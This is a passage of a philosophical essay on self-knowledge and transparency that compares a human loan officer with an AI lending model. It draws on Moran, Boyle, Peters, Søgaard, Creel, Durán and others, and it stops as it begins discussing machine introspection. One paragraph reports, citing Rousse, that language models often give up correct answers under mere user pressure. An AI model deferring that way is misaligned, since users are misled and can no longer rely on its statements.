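It is puzzling that this works, because the missed payments are facts about the applicant and would be facts even if the officer had never opened the file. It is hard to see how she could learn anything about herself from them. Boyle raises the same puzzle about perception in a passage quoted in Ivanchuk's (2025) review of his work, *Matthew Boyle, Transparency and reflection*. A grey cat might be lying on a mat whether or not I perceive it, so its being there is no evidence that I do.

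Alex Byrne answers that the officer makes a fairly ordinary inference. He compares his rule, which takes her from p to "I believe that p", with one that everybody uses, "If the doorbell rings, believe that there is someone at the door". She can follow either rule without examining her own mind. Byrne has a similar rule for intentions, which takes her from "I will refuse him" to "I intend to refuse him".

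A machine could follow such rules. Suppose the second bank has a program that keeps a list of statements about each applicant and uses them to decide on loans. A programmer adds an instruction to print the statements with "I believe that" in front of each when a user asks what the program believes. The reports would match the list almost perfectly, and the program would produce them without examining its own circuits. If Byrne has fully described how people know their own beliefs, the officer's advantage over the program is not a difference in kind.

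Moran thinks something is missing. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), a summary of his book on the subject, he distinguishes two sorts of question that people ask about themselves. Suppose a phone call interrupts the officer's work. Afterwards she may wonder, "What was I about to do with this file?" Moran calls this a theoretical question. The intention already exists, she has to discover what it was, and a colleague who had been watching might be able to tell her. If she asks instead, "What am I going to do with this file?", the question is deliberative, and she answers it by deciding. "Do I think he will default?" could be either sort of question, but normally it is deliberative, and she answers it by weighing the payments against the income and coming to a view.

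Moran calls the resulting statement an avowal, meaning an answer to a question about one's own attitude that one reaches by considering the matching question about the world. He uses the idea to explain why the officer needs no evidence about herself to say what she thinks, and why people still give her statement more weight than anyone else's opinion of what she thinks. This is strange if she is reporting an observation, since a report without evidence usually deserves less trust. On Moran's account, the officer has this standing, which philosophers call first-person authority, because it is up to her what to conclude about the applicant. She also takes responsibility for the conclusion. The applicant would be missing the point if he asked for her evidence that she thinks he will default. He can ask why she thinks so, and then she owes him reasons about his payments and income.

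The program with the list has no such responsibility. It would print "I believe that he missed two payments" whether the statement got onto the list through careful checking or a typing error, and a user who disagrees has to raise it with whoever maintains the list. Byrne may still be right about how the officer's statements come to be true, but Moran explains why the applicant can argue with her about them, which a theory that explained only their accuracy would not do.

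Avowal can fail, and Moran doesn't claim that logic guarantees its success. An officer who sincerely denies that accents matter may notice from her own records that she has refused nearly everyone with a certain accent. She then has to attribute a distrust to herself on the evidence, much as an auditor would. But people can also misuse the auditor's point of view. Moran borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler would be unrealistic about himself if he ignored his record, but if he treats whether he will play tonight as something to predict, he evades a decision that is his to make.

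In *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, Moya (2006) argues that Moran's account runs into circularity or a regress for beliefs that people form by deliberating, and doesn't fit beliefs that they form in other ways. The regress might arise because the officer, after deliberating, has to know what she concluded. If she can know that only by deliberating again, she will never know it. She also has beliefs that she probably never deliberated about, such as that Paris is in France. Moya suspects that Moran gives the will too large a role in the mind.

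### Aware before anyone asks

Boyle's account may avoid both problems, because he thinks a person is already aware of a belief in having it, before any question arises. He takes the idea from Sartre. When someone asks a man what he is doing with his cigarettes, he says at once that he is counting them. His attention was on the cigarettes, and he did not have to watch his hands to find the answer, so he seems to have been aware of what he was doing all along without thinking about it.

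Boyle says the same of belief. When the officer judges that the applicant will default, she treats the question as closed, so she stops looking for evidence and starts on the letter. For Boyle, treating the question as closed already involves an implicit awareness of her own belief. If she later says "I believe he will default", she makes that awareness explicit, and she doesn't need to deliberate again to find out what she concluded. The account can also cover the Paris case, since she treats that question as closed too.

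Boyle objects to every theory on which people find out what they believe, including theories like Byrne's. If someone asks the officer how she knows that she expects the applicant to default, she might reply that she has just judged that he will, that her judgements usually express her beliefs, and that she therefore probably believes it. Roessler's *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge* quotes Boyle's response to this sort of reply, which is that he would want to "speak to the believer herself, not just to her biographer". The officer's report is well supported, but she describes herself as she might describe someone else, so the applicant still hasn't heard from her as the person refusing him.

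Roessler agrees with much of this but raises a difficulty. Boyle wants implicit awareness to be primitive enough for a small child who has beliefs but not yet the concept of belief. But knowing *that* one believes something presumably requires the concept. The child's implicit awareness is therefore not yet knowledge of that kind, and it begins to look like a basis from which the child will later work out what it believes, although Boyle set out to show that no such basis was necessary.

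Roessler suggests a more modest version, in which being implicitly aware of a belief means being able to say what one thinks, when the question comes up, without having to find out. He connects this ability with others that a competent thinker needs, such as answering "How do you know?" and recognising when the honest answer is "I can't tell". A loan officer who could say only "yes", "no" or "yes and no" when the evidence was equally strong on both sides would be poor at judging loans.

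Roessler's version is easier to apply to machines because it specifies abilities we can look for. Language models give the right sort of answer to "How do you know?", but on this view an answer counts only if the model gives it by exercising the same ability that produced the judgement.

### A complete readout

Suppose the first bank installs a brain scanner at the officer's desk. Its screen lists, without error, every belief and intention she has, with the neural activity behind each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts reading one's own brain scans among the ways of learning about one's mind that work equally well for other people's minds. The officer could read a colleague's screen in the same way, however much detail the manufacturer added.

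Now suppose she reads the file, concludes that the applicant will repay, and then looks at the screen, which shows that she firmly believes he will default. If she simply accepts both, she has to say, "He will repay, but I believe that he won't." Philosophers call sentences like this Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore. Both halves could be true, and an observer could readily say that he will repay and that she believes he won't, but she can't simply go on accepting both herself. She may have learned something useful from the screen, perhaps that an old prejudice still affects her. But what she should believe about the applicant depends on the applicant, so she has to go back to the file to decide.

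Patients in psychoanalysis can be in a similar position. Ivanchuk describes a patient from Boyle's book who has absorbed his analyst's outlook so well that he knows immediately which beliefs the analyst would attribute to him. He correctly attributes them to himself without consciously holding them. The self-knowledge that Moran and Boyle have in mind therefore requires more than speed and accuracy. Boyle also cites Freud's remark that a doctor achieves nothing by passing on his knowledge to a patient merely as information.

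An engineer with a complete, labelled record of a network's activations is like someone reading the officer's screen. So is a network that receives its own record as input, if it treats the record as data about a system that happens to be itself. Better instruments would give both more of the kind of knowledge an observer has.

The applicant observes both banks from outside, so he could never know the model's states or the officer's in the way that the officer knows her own beliefs. Users who want to see into machines as they see into their own minds want something they don't have with any other person. With the officer, though, the applicant has someone to ask, who can be expected to mean her answer and to defend it.

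This argument does not make a readout inferior to first-person knowledge. The applicant wants to know what caused his refusal, and he might learn more from a perfect scanner than from the officer. The argument also leaves open whether a machine could have a first-person point of view. It shows only that making the machine transparent, however thoroughly, would not give it one.

### Pains and causes

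Moran's account is mainly about beliefs, desires and intentions. If the officer has toothache, she can't find out that it hurts by answering a question about the world, or decide whether it hurts by weighing reasons. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that a child learns to say "I am in pain" as a replacement for crying, in which case the sentence expresses the pain without reporting a discovery. Others think that we detect pains by some form of inner attention. On either view, we don't know our pains by making up our minds. Moran's account also doesn't apply to many desires. The philosopher Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, follows Moran in separating hunger and thirst from desires that depend on a judgement, such as wanting to learn the drums because it seems worthwhile.

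For the applicant, the most important limit of this method is that it may not reveal what caused the decision. The officer can find reasons to refuse him by looking at the file. But looking there for what led her to refuse him may mislead her, because the file will contain the two missed payments even if it was his accent that put her off. The method works well when she says what she believes, but it will tend to supply a respectable reason when she explains what she did. This may be one source of confabulation.

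Peter Carruthers would extend this worry to the beliefs themselves. He holds that we learn what we believe and want by interpreting ourselves, using the same ability we use to interpret others. He allows that we have more to interpret in our own case, because we can introspect inner speech and mental images. On his view, the officer hears herself think "He'll never pay this back" and takes it as a sign of what she believes, just as she would take the same words from a colleague as a sign of what the colleague believes.

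Some evidence about children supports this view. The psychologist Alison Gopnik found that children learn to attribute beliefs, desires and pretence to themselves at about the same age as they learn to attribute them to others. Young children who have just been tricked are no better at reporting their own earlier false belief than at reporting another person's false belief. Gopnik concludes that we interpret our own minds, and have become so expert at it that we seem to see them directly, as a chess master seems to see that a move is strong.

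Moran has a reply to the case of the tricked child. Avowal works only for present beliefs, and the child cannot recover its old belief by considering the world, because what it now knows supports a different one. The child needs some other method to say what it used to think, and may well be bad at using it. The parallel in Gopnik's results extends beyond this case, though, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the evidence for such views as contentious.

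Carruthers's account raises a harder problem for Moran. The officer might end her deliberation with the silent sentence "He will default" and still go on treating such men as good risks. Moran's view requires that people's conclusions govern what they later think and do, at least most of the time. Whether they do is an empirical question, and analysing the word "believe" cannot answer it.

### Reasons that come true later

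Talk may come to govern conduct because other people insist on it. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) draws on philosophers who think that describing one's own mind is often a way of shaping it. Someone who says "I believe that p" takes on a social role in which others expect her to affirm p when asked and to deny what conflicts with it, and criticise her if she doesn't. Victoria McGeer, one of these philosophers, compares a person who says what she thinks to a driver who says where the car is going. Unlike a passenger, who can only predict, the driver can make her statement true by turning the wheel.

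Peters applies the idea to reasons to argue that human and machine decisions are not equally opaque. Suppose again that the officer refused the first man because of his accent but sincerely told him it was because of two missed payments. Her explanation was false, and nothing she does later can change that. But the applicant, her manager and her colleagues have all heard it, and she now sees herself as someone who refuses people for missed payments.

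Over the next month she gets twenty files. Five applicants have both the accent and the missed payments, five have only the accent, five have only the missed payments, and five have neither. If she went on deciding by accent alone, her stated reason would correctly predict ten of the twenty decisions, no better than tossing a coin. If she held herself to her stated reason completely, it would predict all twenty. More plausibly, she now refuses everyone with missed payments but, because of her old dislike, also refuses two of the five who have only the accent. Her stated reason then predicts eighteen of the twenty decisions, so it has become a good guide to her later decisions even though it was an inaccurate account of her earlier ones.

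The first applicant also benefits, because the officer has told him what would make the difference. If he spends a year repairing his record and comes back, she will find it awkward to refuse him again.

Peters contrasts the officer with a type of system in which one program decides and a second explains the decisions by testing the first from outside. Such an explanation can name the wrong factor, as when missed payments seemed to explain refusals that depended on which side of the river people lived. The explanation has no effect on the first program, so the error persists until a programmer notices it. Peters adds that developers have a reason not to make the first program follow the explanation. They use the complicated program because it is more accurate than any simple rule, and if it had to follow the explanation, they might as well use the explanation alone.

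As evidence that people change to match what they say about themselves, Peters cites follow-ups to experiments on choice blindness, in which people justify a choice they did not make. In one, participants had defended a preference for a photographed face that they had in fact rejected. When they later chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In another, experimenters misled people about which side of a political question they had taken. Many accepted the wrong answer as their own, and the change in their views was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the answer.

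These results show that giving a reason for an attitude can make it last, even if it began as a mistake. They don't show that people go on to apply the reason to new cases, which the twenty files require. A participant who said she liked a face for its smile kept choosing that face, but in describing the follow-ups, Peters doesn't say whether she began to prefer smiling faces in general.

Peters's argument about the reasons people state is more indirect. He argues that if people's accounts of their decisions were often unreliable, others would constantly accuse them of inconsistency, and such accusations are fairly rare. But they may be rare because few people are in a position to make them. One applicant can't see another's file, and "irregular income" is vague enough to cover most refusals. Peters expects the effect to be strongest where others check a person's decisions, as in medicine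 and the courts, and he allows that weakness of will can defeat it. An officer whose refusals nobody reviews is under less pressure to follow the reasons she gives.

Self-regulation can also do harm. A loan officer who wrongly attributes a refusal to the applicant's irregular income may start turning down self-employed people she would previously have accepted. Her explanations would then be more accurate, because irregular income would now affect her decisions, but she would make worse lending decisions.

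Peters also claims that some of the hunches people can't put into words began as explicit reasoning. A doctor learns the grounds for a diagnosis, practises until she recognises the condition at a glance, and eventually forgets the grounds. Her judgement is now opaque to her, but good reasons shaped it. Peters thinks this makes its opacity less troubling than that of a network that found its own correlations in the data. He concedes that people absorb stereotypes in the same way. The contrast is also weaker for language models, because after they have found patterns in data, their developers train them further with human ratings of their answers.

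### What would bind a model

Peters was writing about explanations that a separate program produces. A language model uses one network for both the decision and the explanation, and every token it has produced becomes input for the next. If the clerk pastes a second file into the same conversation, the reason the model gave for the first refusal is still in the text and can affect the second decision. In a new conversation, that reason has no such effect unless someone has saved it and put it back in.

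Rousse sets out what a system would need to answer for its claims. Starting from Moran and Boyle, he lists what people do when they stand behind a belief. They follow the norms of the practice they are engaged in, commit themselves to a claim, keep to it over time, notice when it conflicts with other claims or new evidence, revise it when it turns out to be wrong, and explain all this to others on request. From these abilities he derives four requirements for a machine: a lasting record of its commitments, a way to detect conflicts among them, a motivation to get things right, and revision in response to error. He argues philosophically, without experiments, and presents the requirements as speculative, but they can still be tried out on the bank.

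The model would first need a memory of its commitments. A log of old conversations would not be enough, because it would store "refused because of two missed payments" in the same way as a remark about the weather. The bank could keep a separate ledger of reasons and have its software show the model the relevant entries before each new file. Rousse requires the system to treat an earlier statement as a position it took and may have to defend.

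The reasons would also have to hold across conversations. The officer is one person, so the decisions she made on Tuesday are still hers on Wednesday. Clerks at forty branches may be running the same model at the same moment, and a reason given in one branch has no effect in the others unless they share the ledger. The developer may also retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. Rousse mentions that parallel copies, retraining and rollback break up the continuing subject we normally hold to account. A new version might inherit the ledger, but it would be more like the officer's successor than the officer herself.

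Correction is the hardest of the three to get right, because a system can fail by changing its answer too rarely or too readily. If the applicant replies that he never missed the March payment and attaches a bank statement that proves it, the officer ought to withdraw that reason and reconsider the refusal, along with any other decision that relied on the same faulty record. If he writes only, "I think you are mistaken," she ought to ask him for evidence. Rousse complains that current language models often give way in the second case even when their first answer was correct. He blames this partly on training with human ratings, which rewards deference to the user. A bank could test for this by sending the model both letters many times and counting how often each changes the result. If the bare assertion worked nearly as well as the bank statement, the applicant would have no reason to rely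 on anything the model told him.

Rousse would not be satisfied by a good score. He thinks a model that outputs "You are right, I was mistaken" has produced a suitable sentence but has not done what he requires, which is to withdraw a commitment because the world showed it to be false. By "because" he means more than that new input caused new output. A sceptic could ask how we know that the officer passes this test, since something in her brain also caused her to change her mind. We can observe whether a system changes its answer in response to evidence and resists mere pressure. Rousse doesn't say what further observation would show that it cared about being right. He also leaves open whether a machine could have the necessary abilities without having any experiences.

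On Peters's account, however, people stick to their reasons partly because they could be criticized for abandoning them, and an officer who is consistent only because she fears her manager is still consistent. A court or regulator can likewise hold the bank to the reasons it sends out, so the bank has a motive to maintain the ledger and check each refusal against it. The model's stated reasons would then predict its later decisions, as the officer's do, whether or not the model has beliefs. If a later version of the model ignored the ledger, the applicant's complaint would be against the bank.

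## The view that machines can be made more transparent than people

If the applicant complained to the second bank, its engineers could start with a complete record of the calculation that led to the refusal. Nobody investigating the officer would have such a record. Some philosophers think this makes the network easier to see into than the officer, which reverses the usual comparison.

Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, makes the case with the example of a doctor called Mary. By coincidence, every patient with sleep apnoea she has seen had bushy eyebrows. Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, tells her about his shallow breathing at night, and she diagnoses sleep apnoea. He noticed her looking at his eyebrows the whole time, so he complains to the health authorities. They have no good way to find out whether the eyebrows influenced her. Mary may not know, and most decisions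 don't provide even a clue like her glances. If a network had made the diagnosis, every step between Eric's file and the output would be explicit, and someone could print them all.

### Recording, repeating and altering

The bank's engineer can also repeat the run and change one thing. Suppose the model gave refusal a probability of 0.91. She deletes the missed payments from the file, and the probability falls only to 0.88. She puts them back and swaps the postcode for one across the river, and it falls to 0.24. If the refusal letter gave the missed payments as the reason, she now has good evidence that it was wrong. She can make similar changes inside the network by setting one activation to zero, or to its value in another applicant's run, and letting the calculation continue.

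Nobody can do this with the officer, who would remember the missed payments even if someone blacked them out. A colleague who hasn't seen the file could read the redacted version, but has a different brain. Surgeons can place electrodes in a patient's brain that record hundreds of individual neurons or stimulate a small patch of tissue, but no instrument can return all of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons to the state they were in that afternoon.

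Søgaard distinguishes two ways a network can be opaque. It is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its weights resulted from its training data. A doctor can explain a diagnosis in either way, by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour or by saying that the symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer.

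Other writers have blamed the opacity of networks on five features: their large size, their use of continuous quantities, outputs that aren't proportional to inputs, internal variables with no defined meaning, and training on small batches of data in a particular order. Søgaard tests each feature by adding it to a model that people can easily follow, such as a short set of if-then rules. A rule that refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income uses a continuous quantity and is clear. People also understand an income tax with a threshold, though it isn't proportional to income. But nobody could follow a million nested rules, so size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque.

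Size doesn't explain training-opacity. Even a network with two weights is training-opaque if each weight results from thousands of small adjustments that depended on the order of the data, and nobody recorded that order. A developer could keep such a record. The equivalent for Mary would be a recording of her brain, and perhaps of her surroundings, throughout her life.

On this account, nothing in a deep neural network (DNN) is hidden, but the network is too large to grasp, and its developers may have discarded part of its history. Søgaard therefore remarks that "in a sense, DNNs are not opaque at all" and concludes that they have obvious advantages over people in transparency.

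Machines are more transparent than people here only in a rather thin sense. By Søgaard's own definition, a language model with billions of weights is inference-opaque, because experts can look at all of it and still be unable to say why it refused the applicant. Søgaard accepts this but replies that the officer's brain is inaccessible as well as too complex to grasp. The applicant gains little from being able to access the network if its complexity alone stops everyone from explaining the refusal.

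### Why the numbers may not help

The information scholar Jenna Burrell, whom Creel quotes, attributes the opacity of machine learning to a mismatch between optimisation in many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. A lending policy that considers only income and missed payments has two dimensions, so a loan officer could draw it on paper, with a line separating approvals from refusals. A language model may use several thousand numbers for each token, and training doesn't require any of them to correspond to something people have a word for. A quantity that pushes the model towards refusing a loan might combine the applicant's postcode, their punctuation and the number of days since payday.

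Being able to alter any part of the network is also of limited use. Suppose one unit responds to the postcode and another to the surname, and either is enough to produce a refusal. If an engineer switches off only one of them, the model still refuses, whichever one she picks. She could easily conclude, wrongly, that neither matters. To find such arrangements, she has to switch off units in combination, but even 300 units can be on or off in 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. She cannot test them all, so she needs some idea of what she is looking for before she starts.

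Humphreys thought that some opacity could never be removed. In passages from his 2004 book that Creel quotes, he described processes in which so many parts act at once that their interaction is "its own simplest description". Any shorter account would leave something out, and the full account would be too long for anyone to follow. In such cases, he said, we must "abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency", treat the system as a black box and improve it by trial and error. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg similarly concluded that, for some climate models, no method could show how much each component contributes to a model's successes and failures.

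It isn't clear that trained networks are like this. Søgaard cites work in which a small network learns to imitate a much larger one, which suggests that what the large network does can often be described more briefly. But the small network may reach the same answers in a different way. He also mentions methods that remove 95% of the weights with only a small loss of performance. A model with seven billion weights would still have 350 million left, which is far too many to read.

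### Who can look

The argument from access also depends on somebody having access. Many companies rent a language model over the internet while its developer keeps the weights secret. If the second bank does this, its engineer has only the file and the letter, much like the applicant. Once the developer withdraws that version of the model, nobody else can run the refused application through it again.

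Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by what would have to change to remove it. Opacity is shallow when an applicant doesn't know why a bank refused him, but the bank knows or could find out. This is a matter of power, and the bank could end it by telling him. In standard opacity, the experts don't know either, and may be unable to find out even after research. Deep opacity arises because nobody can know everything a dataset might reveal once someone combines it with other data or invents a new method of analysis. It isn't specific to deep networks. For example, the applicant may hand over a year of bank statements to prove his income, and someone may later infer an illness or his politics from them. Müller worries that people cannot give informed consent to uses of their data that no expert could foresee.

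The argument from access is strongest against shallow opacity, because a law can require the bank or the developer to open its records but can't make the officer's neurons available. The argument is weaker against standard opacity, where access offers a place to start looking. It doesn't help with deep opacity, which would remain even if every engineer understood the network perfectly. The first bank has the same problem, since it also keeps the applicant's statements and could analyse them later.

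Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, compares language models with aircraft. After a crash, investigators use the flight recorder and the wreckage to find the cause, and designers learn from the result. He notes that language models have no equivalent of the flight recorder, and wonders whether anyone could build one at a reasonable cost. Recording looks like the easier part, because a developer who saves the input, the model version and the random draws can recompute the activations instead of storing them. Interpreting the record is much harder. A crash investigator knows what a cracked turbine blade does to an engine, but engineers have no comparable knowledge of most activations. Research on the insides of networks aims to provide it.

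In a comment on Schliesser's post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran says that relying on a language model is much like relying on a human expert. Another commenter, D. S. Battistoli, says that a model differs from a bureaucracy because a ruler can send an auditor to find out how officials reached a decision. The first bank can likewise send an auditor to question the officer. This gives the bank an advantage over the engineer with her unreadable record only if people in the officer's position answer correctly often enough.

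### Creel's case for partial transparency

Creel agrees with Humphreys that complex computation will always remain opaque in some respects, but she denies that this is a reason to give up on transparency. Her three forms of transparency can occur separately, so people can aim for the one that suits their task. Her main example is the Large Hadron Collider. Its detectors register about 600 million particle collisions a second, and software discards all but about 100 of them. Physicists have considered using neural networks for the sorting, which would be faster, but nobody could then reconstruct why the software had kept one collision and discarded another. Some physicists called the prospect a nightmare. They need to know what sort of collision the network discards, because they can't examine those collisions later, but they don't need to follow every unit in the network.

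Creel also discusses LIME, a program that explains one output at a time by testing the system with slightly altered inputs and fitting a simple weighted sum to the results. If a system diagnoses flu, LIME might list the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Creel concedes that the system never calculated such a sum, so the explanation would be of little use to an engineer repairing the system. But a doctor can still see which symptoms influenced this patient's diagnosis, and may notice something absurd, such as a toe injury being treated as evidence of short sight.

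Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, regard such reports as rationalisations. LIME fits a straight line to the model's behaviour near one applicant, so the weights it finds may be wrong for another. Suppose a bank's model adds two points to an applicant's score for every extra £1,000 of income up to £40,000, and nothing after that. For a man who earns £30,000, LIME would correctly show that each extra £1,000 is worth two points. If he then raises his income to £55,000, he will expect fifty more points but get twenty.

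The explanation was true of the applicant's case but not as a general rule. This is a problem for Creel only if nobody tells the applicant how far it applies. Any explanation short enough to be useful will have limits. Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where a one-page summary leaves out a great deal and a half-page summary leaves out more. The bank could tell the applicant that its explanation holds for incomes near his own, and test how quickly it becomes inaccurate as incomes move further from his.

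### Reliability instead of transparency

Some philosophers think transparency is the wrong goal. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) argues that we are justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable system produced it, a view he calls computational reliabilism. A system is reliable if it would give true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time across an appropriate range of cases. A good record so far is not enough by itself, but nobody has to trace how the system computed the output. He compares this to our trust in a microscope, which depends on the laws of optics used in its design, the skill of its user and a scientific community that can check what the user reports.

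Durán groups the evidence for reliability into three types of indicator. Technical indicators include error rates, tests against independent data and the past success of the methods. Scientific indicators concern whether the system incorporates accepted theories and expert knowledge. Social indicators come from debate among the people who might use the outputs. For example, after a system called BenevolentAI proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19, other scientists warned that the drug might harm patients with weak immune systems, and the team accepted limits on when to rely on the proposal.

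Durán illustrates the difference between accuracy and reliability with a network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Using over 1,850 identity photographs, they found that the network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that, given a random photograph from each group, it would rate the criminal's face as the more criminal about 95 times in 100. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than guessing, which they took as evidence that it had found a real pattern. Durán replies that the network is unreliable however well it scores, because crime depends on laws and social conditions that it has no information about. He adds that inspecting the network wouldn't have justified its outputs, because pointing to a calculation doesn't show that it is right.

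One can, however, show that a calculation is wrong in this way. Creel had made a similar point earlier. Humphreys had advised treating opaque systems as black boxes, and she objected that this leaves artefacts undetected, meaning behaviour the designers neither expected nor wanted. In one example, engineers at Google generated pictures of the features an image classifier used to identify dumbbells, and found arms attached to the weights. The classifier had been labelling dumbbells successfully, perhaps because most of its training pictures showed somebody lifting the dumbbell. The engineers could not have detected the problem from its successes, and they would probably not have thought to test it for arms.

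The same could be true of the face network. Suppose it was responding to shirt collars, because the people without convictions had dressed up for their photographs. Durán's objection from criminology would be correct, but the next team couldn't learn from it that collars were the problem or what to remove from the pictures. He allows in a footnote that a supporter of explanatory methods could argue along these lines. His account also allows a bank to count an inspection of its network as one more indicator of reliability. Unlike Creel, he thinks we can be justified without such an inspection.

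Creel also objects that a reliable black box doesn't explain anything. For example, a well-known model in political science predicts that the party in power will win re-election if the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust, but political scientists still want to know how a strong economy produces votes. Durán could reply that he set out to say when we may believe an output, which is a different task from explaining it.

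That reply won't satisfy the applicant. Even if the bank's model is right about 95 applicants in 100, he wants to know whether he is one of the other five. A model can also be less reliable in some places than in others. According to Durán, IBM's cancer system, Watson for Oncology, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' judgement. Even within one country, a model may be less reliable for a man with an unusual working life. Durán also admits that he doesn't yet have a full account of how to weigh the indicators when they conflict.

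### Justification instead of explanation

Babic and colleagues think the applicant is owed a justification based on what they call normative reasons, which count in favour of a decision whether or not anyone acted on them. An American appeal court normally asks whether the reasons in a trial judge's opinion are sound, not whether they were what actually led her to the decision. Likewise, they argue, a bank or hospital should show that its decision was right by acceptable standards. We may trust a system that is reliable and justifiable even if we can't understand it, as people trust paracetamol although researchers don't fully know how it works.

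In Babic and colleagues' main example, a system has placed a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. The hospital could justify this by comparing his need, his chance of surviving the operation and the years he might gain with those of the other patients. It would also have to look at the whole queue, because Tom's position would be hard to justify if the first fifty places went to white patients over fifty in poor health and the next fifty to healthy black patients in their twenties. Babic and colleagues want people, not software, to do this reasoning, because what most people prefer doesn't settle what is right. Having to give reasons also restrains those in power, since others can challenge those reasons. They still recommend simple, readable models for critical decisions where such models work well enough.

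This seems right about Eric's treatment and Tom's place in the queue, where the main question is what should happen to them. It works less well when the complaint is about how somebody reached the decision. If the officer refused the applicant because of his accent, an appeal that considered only the missed payments she cited would uphold the refusal, and he would still have a grievance. Babic and colleagues grant that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal court, so a judge's motives are sometimes relevant. They also suggest that we may want the decision about Tom never to depend on race or religion, whatever the consequences. To find out whether it did, the hospital needs to know something about what determined his place in the queue.

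Another of their examples supports the same conclusion. They imagine a system for allocating organs that is simple and fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system may not make us trust it, since anyone who understood this one would stop trusting it. But people would be right to stop, and they could do so only because the system was transparent. Suppose drivers of red sports cars have a 45 per cent chance of getting a kidney and other patients have a 50 per cent chance. A reviewer who saw only the outcomes would need the records of roughly 800 of these drivers to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and would first have to think to ask what patients drive.

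Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, proposes that where we cannot understand how a system works, people should at least be able to contest its outputs. Amazon, for instance, abandoned a recruitment program after discovering that it marked down CVs containing words associated with women. People can contest a decision without a theory of the network. An applicant can challenge a bank's decision by sending a statement that proves he made his March payment. But he will think of sending it only if the bank has told him that the March payment counted against him, and it will help him only if what the bank told him was true.

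## The view that a machine could report on its own states

The applicant could most easily learn why he was refused if the model itself could tell him. If a language model could detect that his postcode had pushed it towards refusal, and say so, he would not need an engineer or a readable map of the network. He could learn about the model's decision by asking, as he hopes to learn about the officer's, and this would be closer to human transparency than any log of activations. Language models already answer such questions fluently, but whether the answers could come from introspection depends partly on what counts as introspection in a machine. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed conflicting definitions.

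### Introspection in any kind of mind

In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) ask what introspection could be like in any mind, including those of animals, aliens and machines, and set aside the dispute over how it works in humans. On their definition, a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states and can use that information to control what it is doing. The officer would be introspecting if she noticed that she was irritable because she had skipped lunch, and so put the applicant's file aside until the afternoon. The states must be mental, but the system needn't represent them as mental, so a creature without the concept of a mood could still introspect its moods.

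Kammerer and Frankish then describe several ways in which introspection could vary. It can be more or less direct, just as the mercury in a thermometer responds to the heat around it while a weather app relies on a long chain of measurements and transmissions. A mind might register its anger immediately or infer it from its own raised voice. The result can resemble a sensation or a conceptual thought, and the process can be fixed or trainable. A mind may have a single introspective process or many that don't coordinate. In this framework, rival theories of human self-knowledge, such as inner sense and Gopnik's account of self-interpretation, describe different possible minds.

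Minds could also differ in which of their own states they can distinguish. People can't introspect how much energy a thought uses or when they acquired a belief, but a computer can easily track its memory use and when each file last changed. A bank's model with this kind of access could report to the applicant something the officer couldn't, such as that the weight it gives postcodes dates from a batch of records added in 2019.

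The same freedom could make the machine's reports useless to the applicant. Kammerer and Frankish imagine a "neuralist", a creature that introspects in terms of dopamine levels and firing rates. The applicant might learn as little from a model's accurate report of a high value in one of its units as Lucie learned from the number 13,483. Kammerer and Frankish expect machines that deal with people, such as care robots, to need concepts close to ours, while machines that mostly communicate with one another may not.

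Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, objects that their definition covers too much to be a subject of research. He parodies it with "bistrospection", any process by which a cognitive system represents local restaurants in a way that it can use to control its behaviour. Someone who looks up nearby restaurants on a phone is bistrospecting, and so are aliens who land in front of an Indian restaurant and mistake it for a rival group's fuel store. Studying one case would teach us nothing about the other. Stoljar compares the project to a science of Tuesdays, which would fail because the things that happen on Tuesdays have too little in common.

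Kammerer and Frankish exclude a scientist who learns about her own mind from brain scans because, they say, with present technology she couldn't usually use the results to control her behaviour as she goes along. Stoljar is baffled that the exclusion depends on the state of technology, and the scanner on the officer's desk would avoid it, since the officer could glance at the screen between files. He proposes a narrower definition with two further requirements. The states must be conscious, and the process must differ from the perception and inference a system uses to learn about others' conscious states. This definition excludes both the scanner and self-interpretation.

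If introspection required consciousness, the applicant would first need to know whether the model was conscious, and nobody knows how to settle that. Some people reserve the word "mental" for conscious beings. Kammerer and Frankish reply that we can invent another word for states that play the same role without consciousness, and ask the same questions about those. The applicant could accept this, because a true report that his postcode tipped the decision would help him whether or not the model had experiences. He has more reason to require a distinctive process than to require consciousness, because without such a process the model's report might contain nothing that an outsider couldn't infer from the same text.

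Browning and Veit, in *Studying Introspection in Animals and AIs*, suggest narrowing the search by asking which kinds of introspection would be useful for a machine's purpose. A loan model could benefit from a signal that a file is unlike anything in its training data, but would gain little from knowing how much energy it uses on each file. This gives researchers something definite to look for, although an ability can be useful without training having produced it.

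### A model that guesses its own temperature

The definitions of introspection proposed for language models differ mainly over how a report must be produced. Much of the argument concerns the example of a model estimating its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is.

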